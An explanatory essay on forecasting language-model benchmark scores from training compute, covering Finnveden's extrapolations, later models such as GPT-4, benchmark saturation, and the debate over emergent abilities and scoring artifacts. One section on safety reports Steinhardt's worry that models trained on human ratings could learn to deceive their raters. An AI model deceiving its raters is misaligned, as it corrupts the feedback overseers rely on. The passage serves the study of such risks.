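Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the lower limit is about 3 × 10²⁶ and the main range is 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹. At the post's 2020 price of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the lower limit would cost about $1 billion and the main range $100 billion to $1 trillion. The post then lowers the cost by perhaps a factor of ten to allow for better software and possible shortages of text, and by another factor of ten for cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter puts the corresponding model at about 10¹⁵ parameters,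 nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3.

GPT-3's overall performance seemed to follow the trend of the smaller models, so Finnveden thought it less likely that scaling alone would produce a big surprise across a wide range of tasks. Finnveden allowed that results on narrow tasks might still surprise people.

### Checking against PaLM

Google trained PaLM (2022), which has 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. This took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times as many as for GPT-3. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM's scores to the old graph without refitting the curves. The average was on the trend. SuperGLUE was above its curve, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on theirs, and passage completion, Winograd problems and factual questions were below theirs. ANLI improved a lot, which is consistent with an S-shaped curve.

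Finnveden did not rely much on the average because the categories are weighted arbitrarily. Being on trend was also arguably slightly disappointing, because two years had passed and Google reported improvements to its methods, while the extrapolation assumed no such improvements.

The comparison may have slightly understated PaLM's performance relative to the curves, though. Google had not published a comparable loss, so Finnveden estimated PaLM's position on the axis with a formula based on its size and data. GPT-3's position came from its measured loss, which was slightly worse than the formula predicts. If PaLM's loss was also slightly worse than predicted, PaLM belongs further left, where the curves are lower and its scores compare better with them.

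### Switching to the Chinchilla formula

By then Hoffmann and colleagues had published their recipe for smaller models trained on more text, which should let developers reach the same loss, and so any given score, with less compute. One reader of the 2022 post overlaid the two sets of curves and concluded that 10²⁵ operations would be enough for results that had seemed to need 10²⁷. Finnveden answered that this overstated the gain, because the 2020 extrapolation had already assumed that data would have to grow faster than Kaplan and colleagues' compute formula implied. The two papers' losses are also not comparable, because they were measured on different text split into different tokens, so a loss of 1.9 in one need not mean the same quality of prediction in the other.

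In a third post, published in 2023, Finnveden avoided this problem by converting models instead of losses. For each GPT-3 model, Finnveden used the old formulas to find the smallest combination of parameters and tokens that would reach the model's measured loss, then put those two numbers into the Chinchilla formula without the constant 1.69. Without that constant, the formula gives the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove.

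For PaLM, using the actual parameter and token counts directly gives about 0.23. Doing the same for the small GPT-3 models would again have made them look too good, because they were trained on a surplus of text. For the smallest model, the direct method implies about four times as much effective compute as the indirect one.

The new axis also dealt with a weakness of the old one, which was that total loss has a floor, so a trend in log loss must eventually break down even if test scores keep rising. In 2020 Finnveden had already guessed that reducible loss would track the remaining errors on a test more steadily.

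### PaLM-2 and GPT-4

The 2023 post adds two models. PaLM-2's size (340 billion parameters) and amount of training data (3.6 trillion tokens) came from a leak to the press. Google had reported only one-shot scores for it, so Finnveden compared them with one-shot scores from the earlier models. The pattern across categories was much like PaLM's. PaLM-2's average was slightly above the trend if its effective compute was at the low end of the plausible range, 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and slightly below it at the high end, 1.4 × 10²⁵.

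Finnveden used an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4's training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores on only four of the more than twenty tests in the original graphs. GPT-4 scored above the predicted curve on ARC (school science questions), matched it on HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene), and fell below it on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and DROP (questions about a paragraph that often need arithmetic). The average of the four was again on trend. Finnveden had expected better methods to put GPT-4 above the trend, and judged the result to be perhaps slightly below it.

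These results are only weak evidence for the logistic curve over the straight line, because the two predict nearly the same scores. In the worked example above, a model with eight times the compute would score 69 percent on the line and 68 on the logistic. With about 67 times the compute, which was GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3, the scores would be 78 and 76. Differences of one or two points are well within the scatter of the individual categories, so neither PaLM nor GPT-4 could show which curve was right. The results do suggest that the average did not depart sharply from the earlier trend in either direction between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

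In the discussion that followed, Finnveden estimated from the graph fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM that an average score of 90 percent would require about one order of magnitude more compute, and 95 percent about three. Counting from GPT-4, that is roughly 2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The second figure is close to the bottom of the main range from 2020.

### When the tests were nearly solved

The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores, from Brown and colleagues, with scores for two later models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenAI published the GPT-4 scores. DeepSeek published the DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores, which are for the base version, before any training as an assistant. All scores are in percent and not normalised.

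| Test | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro base (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder set) | 51.5 | 96.3 | |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 95.3 | 88.0 |
| WinoGrande | 77.7 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| DROP | 36.5 | 80.9 | 88.7 |
| TriviaQA | 71.2 | | 85.6 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the hardware and the length of training rather than on benchmark scores. For several other models, including Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, so using those estimates to test a curve that predicts scores from compute would be circular.

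DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute has to be calculated from its parameter and token counts. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. SemiAnalysis lists 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion and a release date of April 24, 2026. LabIndex's *DeepSeek V4* gives 33 trillion training tokens. Multiplying the active parameters by the training tokens, and then by six, gives about 10²⁵ operations, half of GPT-4's training compute.

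ARC and HellaSwag were therefore nearly solved by March 2023, with less than 100 times GPT-3's compute. The 2020 post's forecast was too cautious on these two tests. It had said that getting there with a 100-fold increase would be somewhat surprising, and that the minimum was about 1,000-fold. At the post's own prices, GPT-4's compute would have cost around $90 million, not $1 billion.

Part of the gap may come from a change in how the questions were asked. OpenAI showed GPT-4 all the answer options and asked for a letter, whereas GPT-3's prompts did not show the options together. Being able to compare the options makes the task easier, and this could have had a large effect on ARC, where the score nearly doubled. Nobody seems to have published GPT-4's scores under the old procedure, so the size of the effect is unknown.

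Scores on the other tests stayed below the top for longer. WinoGrande offers two options, so GPT-4's 87.5 percent is only 75 percent after normalising for random guessing. GPT-4 was well short of the top on DROP, and three years later DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed more than a tenth of the available credit on DROP and a seventh of the questions in TriviaQA. For these tests, Finnveden was right that a hundredfold increase would not be enough.

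Raw compute is arguably the wrong measure, since the curves describe 2020 methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. GPT-4's report came out 2.8 years after the GPT-3 paper, and at that rate better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 150. Together with the 67-fold increase in raw compute, this puts GPT-4 about four orders of magnitude past GPT-3, between Finnveden's minimum of three and the main range of five to six. The same calculation puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro about six orders of magnitude past GPT-3, yet it still doesn't score near the top of the tests in the table, which would make the forecast slightly too optimistic.

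The adjustment is very rough. The sixfold rate describes general capability, and many recent efficiency gains may have gone into mathematics and programming rather than everyday common sense. DeepSeek also gave its model no solved examples on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, while GPT-4 was given ten and five, respectively. Still, the adjustment matters, because on the tests that models mastered first, the forecast was more than ten times too high in raw operations but about right in effective compute.

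No model on Epoch AI's list has yet used the raw training compute that Finnveden thought would probably suffice. The largest well-supported estimate there is 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok-3. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* calculates that data centre campuses planned for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, almost exactly Finnveden's range. The parameter forecast was the least accurate: DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters even counting the inactive ones, about 600 times fewer than the forecast 10¹⁵. The 2020 formulas favoured huge models trained on relatively little text, but after Chinchilla developers moved towards smaller models trained on more text.

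### Wrong answer keys and the ceiling

One objection to these extrapolations is that faulty questions put a benchmark's real ceiling below 100 percent. An NLP researcher made a similar point to Finnveden in 2020, noting that people disagree about the right answer on many language tests. A human score of 90 percent may therefore reflect unclear questions, and a model that matches it isn't necessarily reliable.

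Wrong answers also distort the forecast at scores well below the ceiling. If the logistic in the worked example levels off at 95 instead of 100, with the same score and midpoint slope, reaching 90 percent takes 5.6 tenfold steps instead of 4.5, and the curve never reaches 95 percent. Assuming a ceiling of 100 when it is actually 95 therefore underestimates the compute needed for 90 percent by a factor of more than ten.

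Finnveden's allowance of 5 points above human performance is a partial answer, though 5 may not be the right number. Later scores, such as GPT-4's 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, are better evidence. Unless GPT-4 had seen the answers in training, its score means that at most about 5 percent of the questions are beyond a good model's reach. Label noise therefore can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 88 percent, but it might explain why the record has barely moved since 2023. LLM Stats, which collects developers' own figures, lists the highest HellaSwag score as 95.4 percent, by Claude 3 Opus. However, its table includes only 26 models, and developers have little reason to keep reporting results on a test where their models already score near the maximum.

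Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to settle such cases statistically. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but not near that limit, they call it stagnated, and a later kind of model may still score clearly higher. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high saturation score. Forty had documented problems such as wrong labels or leaked questions, and these were more often saturated. They were also 21 months older on average, so the study can't show whether wrong labels cause the plateau.

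Its count of 29 is rough because it depends on how much credit a benchmark gets for having many questions. Akhtar and colleagues report that when they gave full credit, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The study also uses the highest score so far as its estimate of the ceiling. This leaves WinoGrande's position unclear, because a best score in the high eighties could reflect bad questions or models that can still improve.

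### Can a logistic be trusted before its midpoint?

The other main objection is that logistic curves forecast badly, as Sandberg and colleagues found for data that stop before the midpoint. Finnveden gave this problem as the reason for also fitting straight lines. The percentage scale reduces the problem somewhat, because a test score has a known maximum near 100, whereas the ceiling of an epidemic is unknown in advance. Finnveden fixed the floor, the ceiling and a midpoint score of 50 percent before fitting, which left only the position of the midpoint and the steepness to estimate. GPT-3's scores in several categories had also already passed the midpoint.

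Fixing the ceiling doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because a logistic curve is symmetrical. It assumes that scores which rise quickly from chance will also approach the ceiling quickly. That is false for a test with many easy questions and a few very hard ones, and the early scores can't reveal the problem. A reader of the 2023 post recommended a more flexible curve, the broken neural scaling law, whose slope can change partway. Finnveden thought it plausible that progress at the bottom of the curve is a poor guide to progress at the top, but doubted that a curve could be fitted to the last few points alone when the data were so noisy.

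## The 2022 list of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Other model families showed the same pattern as GPT-3's addition scores, and Wei and colleagues collected the examples in a 2022 survey. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. For their main charts, they plotted previously published scores against training compute.

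The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied it to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and "phase transition" for the sharp ones. Wei and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's definition but dropped the distinction. Their definition doesn't require a sharp change, so scores of 0, 5, 15 and 30 percent at four increasing model sizes would arguably satisfy it. They introduce sharpness only when they describe the chart, which they say has a critical threshold.

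Some scientists object to the word "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that in other sciences it means at least that a system has reorganised, so that a new and often simpler description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. A surprising test score is not evidence of such a reorganisation. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call the 2022 definition the most used in the academic literature, but add that most of the 137 abilities on the list have not been tested for such an internal mechanism.

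### Eight tests

The survey's main figure has one chart for each of eight tests, and each point is a separate model. The table gives the smallest model that scored clearly above chance. The last column, calculated from the survey's list of models, shows how much more compute that model used than the next smaller one in its family. LaMDA and PaLM are Google's models, and Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind's.

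| Test | First model above chance | Training compute | Step from next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 times |
| The same | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 times |
| Converting phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling | about as for arithmetic | | |
| Unscrambling words | about as for arithmetic | | |
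| Questions in Persian | PaLM, 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 8 times |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
| Learning directions in a grid drawn as text | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
| The same | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
| The same | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

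Each threshold in this table marks the first sign of an ability, even if the model still gets most answers wrong. For example, GPT-3's threshold for three-digit addition is 13 billion parameters, and at that size it got about 8 percent of the sums right.

TruthfulQA consists of questions selected because GPT-3 models got them wrong. No GPT-3 model beat chance on it, but the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance.

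The survey also lists techniques that help only models above a certain size. In LaMDA, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only at 68 billion parameters or more. But training a model to write down its working for eight-digit addition helped at about 40 million parameters. The compute threshold for Word in Context, the highest on the list, is about 28,000 times the threshold for this addition training, the lowest.

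### Word in Context

Each question in the Word in Context test has two sentences that share a word, and the model must decide whether the word means the same thing in both. Random guessing scores 50 percent on average. The largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4 percent on the official test set, even with 32 solved examples in its prompt. OpenAI's researchers tried several other wordings of the prompt without success.

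OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design contributed to its poor score on the task. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it processes the first sentence without access to the second. A bidirectional model can use the whole input at every point, which seems useful for comparing two sentences. BERT-Large, a much smaller bidirectional model, had scored 69.6 percent after further training on the task. The researchers therefore suggested building a bidirectional model of about GPT-3's size.

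Chinchilla's results seemed to confirm the suspicion. It also reads from left to right, and even its largest version scored no better than chance when given one solved example. Google then tested PaLM, another left-to-right model. The 62-billion-parameter version used about as much training compute as GPT-3. The 540-billion-parameter version used nearly nine times as much and scored well above chance, without the redesign that OpenAI's researchers had proposed. Wei and colleagues present this as a historical example of scale producing an ability that smaller models had not shown.

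PaLM's result shows that a left-to-right model can do the task, but the design may still have been a handicap, since a bidirectional model might have done it with far less compute.

A size of 540 billion parameters is not a natural boundary either. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model almost as large as PaLM scored 48.6 percent with no examples, 51.3 with one and 58.5 with several. The same table lists GPT-3 at 48.6 percent with one example and 55.3 with several. Wei and colleagues set GPT-3's 55 percent aside because it did not seem to result from scale and did not hold up on the official test set. That is a fair reason, but the evidence for a sharp threshold then depends on one-shot scores. With several examples, the two models' scores look more like a gradual rise above chance.

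### What a threshold depends on

All three model families rose above chance on MMLU at similar amounts of training compute, somewhere below 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations. Their thresholds differ more when measured in parameters, ranging from 70 to 280 billion, mostly because Chinchilla trained on about four times as much text as Gopher.

Neither parameter count nor training compute alone determines whether a model has an ability. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM had used the least compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from training text with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody has trained the models needed to separate these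 possible causes. Wei and colleagues also say that the size at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability.

The question format also affects scores. On MMLU, a model normally has to give the letter of one of the listed options. In the cloze format, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-3, the prompt leaves out the list, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models both ways. On the harder set of ARC science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance in the cloze format. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored higher with letters (93.7 percent) than in the cloze format (69.0 percent).

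Gu and colleagues also tracked one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. Its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²² operations, roughly a twentieth of the lowest MMLU threshold in the table. That amount falls between the training compute of the two largest Gopher models, so the results need not conflict.

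Wei and colleagues had thought it striking that a model might need to be larger than the MMLU threshold to answer knowledge questions across many subjects. The cloze scores make that unlikely. Pythia-1B, with a billion parameters, scored 31.1 percent on MMLU in the cloze format, modestly but clearly above the 25 percent expected from guessing on 14,000 questions. At least part of what smaller models lack is the skill of answering with a letter.

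Training data can teach that skill to smaller models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines developers' growing use of knowledge about tests in training, which is different from leaking the test questions. According to a summary by their employer, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, older and newer models follow the same trend on MMLU after an adjustment for this kind of training, and accuracy starts to rise at much smaller sizes.

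### Few sizes and chosen examples

The survey includes eight sizes of GPT-3 and thirteen of LaMDA, but only four each of Gopher and Chinchilla and three of PaLM. The second-largest Gopher and Chinchilla models, both with 7 billion parameters, scored near chance on MMLU. The largest model in each family used dozens of times more compute, and the shape of the rise between the two is unknown, as it is for GPT-3's three-digit addition.

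The examples were also chosen to be striking. To see how common sudden jumps are, two of the survey's authors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by eye. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as ones on which no model beat chance. The other 40 were too noisy, had too few questions or did not fit for some other reason. They acknowledge that "near-random" is a judgement, but say they both agreed with confidence on every task they labelled emergent. With more than 200 noisy curves, a few will look sudden by luck. One of the emergent tasks, on logical arguments, has 32 questions, so a score near 50 percent is uncertain by about 9 percentage points.

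Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 are on the list because PaLM was the first model to score above chance on them. The comparison includes other developers' models as well as smaller versions of PaLM. All 14 tasks on which the middle-sized PaLM beat larger models from other developers are among these 42, so size cannot be the whole explanation for at least a third of them.

Arithmetic is a poor example of sudden improvement. Five versions of a simple arithmetic test are on the list of tasks that improved smoothly, and a relatively small share of mathematical tasks overall were emergent. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task improved suddenly.

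### Why sudden abilities worried safety researchers

Concern about abilities appearing suddenly predates the 2022 list. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, used GPT-3's arithmetic as an example of how quickly an ability can appear, and asked what would happen if the next one were hacking, which people could misuse before anyone had time to respond. Steinhardt also expected deceptive behaviour to emerge as models got better at planning, because developers increasingly train them on human ratings, and deceiving the raters can earn higher ratings. Steinhardt estimated that new abilities had taken between six months and five years to become widespread after their first signs, while institutions often need years or decades to react.

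Early in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a developer can justify a larger training run because its loss is predictable, but cannot tell from the loss which abilities the model will gain. Safety tests on a small model can miss a harmful ability that only the larger one has. The examples Ganguli and colleagues gave were harmless, so they were inferring that dangerous abilities could appear in the same way.

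Besides three-digit addition, they used MMLU, where Gopher went from under 30 percent to 60, and a test of writing short programs. On that test, Google's models went from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude. These rises are less steep than they sound. Both come to roughly 20 points per tenfold increase in compute or parameters, about the rate at which GPT-3 improved on TriviaQA, which nobody called a jump. The surprise lay in the long flat stretch before them. (If Gopher's whole rise happened in a small part of the gap between its models, it was steeper.)

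For safety, though, the gap between model sizes may matter as much as the true curve. A developer who goes from 62 to 540 billion parameters in one step gets the whole change in ability at once, even if it would have been gradual across intermediate models. Smaller steps would help with this, but not with the other kind of surprise that Ganguli and colleagues describe, in which nobody thinks to test for an ability. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found that they could get it to discuss anything.

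Steinhardt's *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* later offered a rule of thumb for anticipating new abilities. An ability is a good candidate to appear later if it would help a model predict its training text and the model does not have it yet. The rule does not indicate the model size at which to expect the ability. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the record of predicting abilities before scaling "decidedly mixed".

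### What the survey said about scoring

Wei and colleagues had few explanations for the jumps. One guess was that a problem with many consecutive steps needs a model with enough layers to carry them out. They also raised the possibility that exact match, which credits only fully correct answers, was hiding earlier, smaller improvements. (A re-analysis in 2023 made scoring its main explanation, and Wei later replied.)

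To check whether small models were making progress that their scores missed, "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" measured cross-entropy loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. If the small models were making no progress, their loss should have been flat too. It fell on all six tasks, even among models whose scores stayed near chance. On the three tasks where the model writes out an answer, the loss fell continuously, but its rate of improvement changed at about the model size where the score jumped.

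The other three were classification tasks, where the model picks from given options. A falling loss can mislead on these tasks because a model can lower its loss just by becoming less confident, without getting more answers right. For example, if two models guess at random on yes-or-no questions, one putting 99 percent probability on its guess and the other 60 percent, both are right half the time. But the average loss on the correct answer is 2.31 for the first and 0.71 for the second, because confident mistakes add so much to the loss.

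As LaMDA grew, its loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models producing less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at a certain size, where accuracy also rose substantially. For these tasks, the early fall in loss is therefore weak evidence that the small models were learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives two further reasons to doubt that exact-match scoring explains all the jumps. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under every score that BIG-Bench provides, including some that give credit for partly matching text. Also, five of the eight tests in the paper's main figure are classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be right in every part. But each classification question is still marked either right or wrong, so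 accuracy can jump even when the probabilities the model gives to the answers change gradually.

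## Re-scoring the same answers with partial credit

Wei and colleagues mentioned exact-match scoring in 2022 as one possible reason for the jumps on their list. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made scoring the main explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that a model's answers can improve gradually with size while a strict marking rule gives no credit until the answers are almost perfect. If so, marking the same answers by a more lenient rule should turn the jump into a smooth curve. The BIG-Bench team had already noticed that accuracy can jump on a task where the loss does not, and Schaeffer and colleagues turned that observation into predictions they could check.

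### From loss to exact match

The argument starts with the loss on the correct answer. Because the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, the probability is

p = e^(−loss)

If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose the correct answer is k tokens long and exact match gives credit only when all of them are right. If each token comes out right with the same probability p, independently of the others, then

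exact match ≈ p^k = e^(−k × loss)

and the expected number of wrong tokens is k × (1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | All five right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3 percent | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17 percent | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59 percent | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86 percent | 0.15 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by one each time.

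Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose token edit distance as an alternative score, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. When the answer has the right length, this is usually the number of wrong tokens, so it changes linearly with p.

The rate at which the loss falls with size also affects how sudden the exact-match curve looks. In the invented example below, the loss on the answer's tokens halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

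| Parameters | Loss per token | One-token answer right | Four-token answer right | Wrong tokens out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.0 | 14 percent | 0.03 percent | 3.5 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 37 percent | 1.8 percent | 2.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61 percent | 14 percent | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78 percent | 37 percent | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88 percent | 61 percent | 0.5 |

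Across the three smallest models, scores rise steadily on one-token answers, but on four-token answers they are nearly flat and have only just started to rise. The four-token scores are the one-token scores moved down two rows, because quadrupling the number of tokens has the same effect on k × loss as quadrupling the loss. Here, it takes two tenfold increases in model size to offset that.

When the loss follows a power law, a longer answer moves the whole climb to larger models and lengthens the flat stretch before it, but doesn't make the climb steeper on a logarithmic axis. Compounding over tokens can therefore easily explain why small models score almost nothing. A very steep rise is harder to explain, because the loss would have to fall unusually fast.

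The formula is a rough approximation. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent and that p varies between tokens. They use the power law only as an illustration, since the argument works for any smooth fall in loss.

### Thresholds in multiple-choice tests

Errors do not compound on multiple-choice tests, so Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps there to a threshold in the usual scoring rule. A model gets one point if it gives the right option the highest probability and zero otherwise.

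The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, avoids this threshold by using the probabilities themselves. For each option, take the difference between the model's probability and the ideal one (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. A perfect answer scores 0, and a model that gives 0.25 to each of four options scores 0.75. Here are four imaginary models answering one question:

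| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Each of the other two | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.34 |

Model C gives the right option only slightly more probability than model B does, but C scores 1 for accuracy and B scores 0. The Brier score changes less between B and C than between A and B, where accuracy doesn't change.

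However, a jump on one question does not make the whole test score jump. If the right option becomes the model's top choice at a different model size on each of 1,000 questions, the average score rises gradually, just as averaging over tasks smoothed GPT-3's overall score. The threshold makes the test score jump only if many questions cross it at about the same model size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

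### Too few questions to see a small score

A strict rule also makes it hard to tell a weak model from one that has learned nothing. A model that gets each of five tokens right a quarter of the time has a true exact-match accuracy of about 0.1 percent. On a test of 100 questions, it has about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of getting every question wrong and scoring zero.

With 2,000 questions, the number in each of GPT-3's arithmetic tests, the same model would still score zero about 14 percent of the time. It takes about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Some later forecasting methods rely on collecting at least this many answers. Multiple-choice tests need even more questions because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 26 percent from the 25 percent expected by chance, at two standard errors,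 takes about 7,500 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues list three causes of apparent jumps, in this order: the choice of score, too few questions, and too few large models, which leaves wide gaps in size between the largest models.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, marked again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways, starting with GPT-3. OpenAI let outsiders query models from the GPT-3 family, so the researchers could collect new answers and score them however they liked. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

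Under exact match, scores on questions with four- or five-digit answers stayed flat and then rose suddenly as models got larger. When Schaeffer and colleagues marked the same answers by edit distance, the scores improved steadily with model size. They then generated more questions and found that every model scored above chance even under exact match. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

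These results are good evidence that the small models were making progress that the usual score didn't measure, but weaker evidence that the progress was smooth. OpenAI offered only four sizes at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase, and it skips the 13-billion-parameter model, where scores on two-digit addition had jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues also call the improvement predictable, but they predicted the shape of the curves and did not forecast the largest model's score from those of the three smaller ones.

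Edit distance, too, is an imperfect measure of skill at addition. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 1000, then 9000 is one edit away while 999 is four edits away, even though 999 is closer in value. A small model can also reduce its edit distance by learning to write a number of about the right length, without getting better at adding.

GPT-3's published scores suggest that longer sums are harder for reasons beyond having more digits to get right. The largest model got 80.4 percent of three-digit additions right. If those answers are counted as four digits long, that is about 95 percent accuracy per digit, which would give 76 percent on a five-digit answer. The model scored 25.5 percent on four-digit addition, whose answers have at most five digits. The extra digit therefore accounts for only a small part of the drop, and the rest must come from lower accuracy per digit.

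One possible reason is the way GPT-3 splits up numbers. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) found that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits neighbouring four-digit numbers differently. It cuts 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1. A model has to learn to add numbers split in all of these ways.

### Which scores the jumps appear under

At the time, outsiders could not query the other model families with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results for their second test. Jumps that come from the models should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps that come from the scoring method should be concentrated in a few strict metrics.

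To find possible jumps automatically, they used a formula from the makers of BIG-Bench:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / typical step

The typical step is the square root of the median squared difference between neighbouring models. The result is negative if the highest score comes before the lowest. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the tasks that Wei had labelled by hand as emergent. These appeared under only 4 of the 39 rules, and more than 92 percent of them were scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

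The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two rules, most tasks with real jumps will too. It would be better to compare each rule's share of the jumps with its share of all tasks.

Berti and colleagues object to the formula. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10, so their emergence score is only 8.5, too low to count as emergent. Applying the formula to GPT-3 supports the objection. TriviaQA, where GPT-3's progress was nearly log-linear, gets 6.9, not much below 8.5, while two-digit addition gets 33 and three-digit addition 321. A high emergence score mostly reflects a very flat start, because small early steps make the denominator small. Scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.1 and 30.0 percent would get 50, although the total gain is only five points.

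Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped. When they switched to the Brier score, which BIG-Bench had recorded for the same models, the jumps disappeared. This is closer to a direct test of whether the scoring created the jumps, because the models and questions stayed the same.

But a model can improve its Brier score, like its loss, just by becoming less confident. For random guesses on yes-or-no questions, going from 99 to 60 percent confidence improves the average Brier score from 0.98 to 0.52. Wei and colleagues had found that LaMDA's probabilities became less extreme as the model grew, so part of the smooth improvement may come from lower confidence. Because accuracy and the Brier score measure different things, a smooth Brier curve does not show that the jump in accuracy was an illusion.

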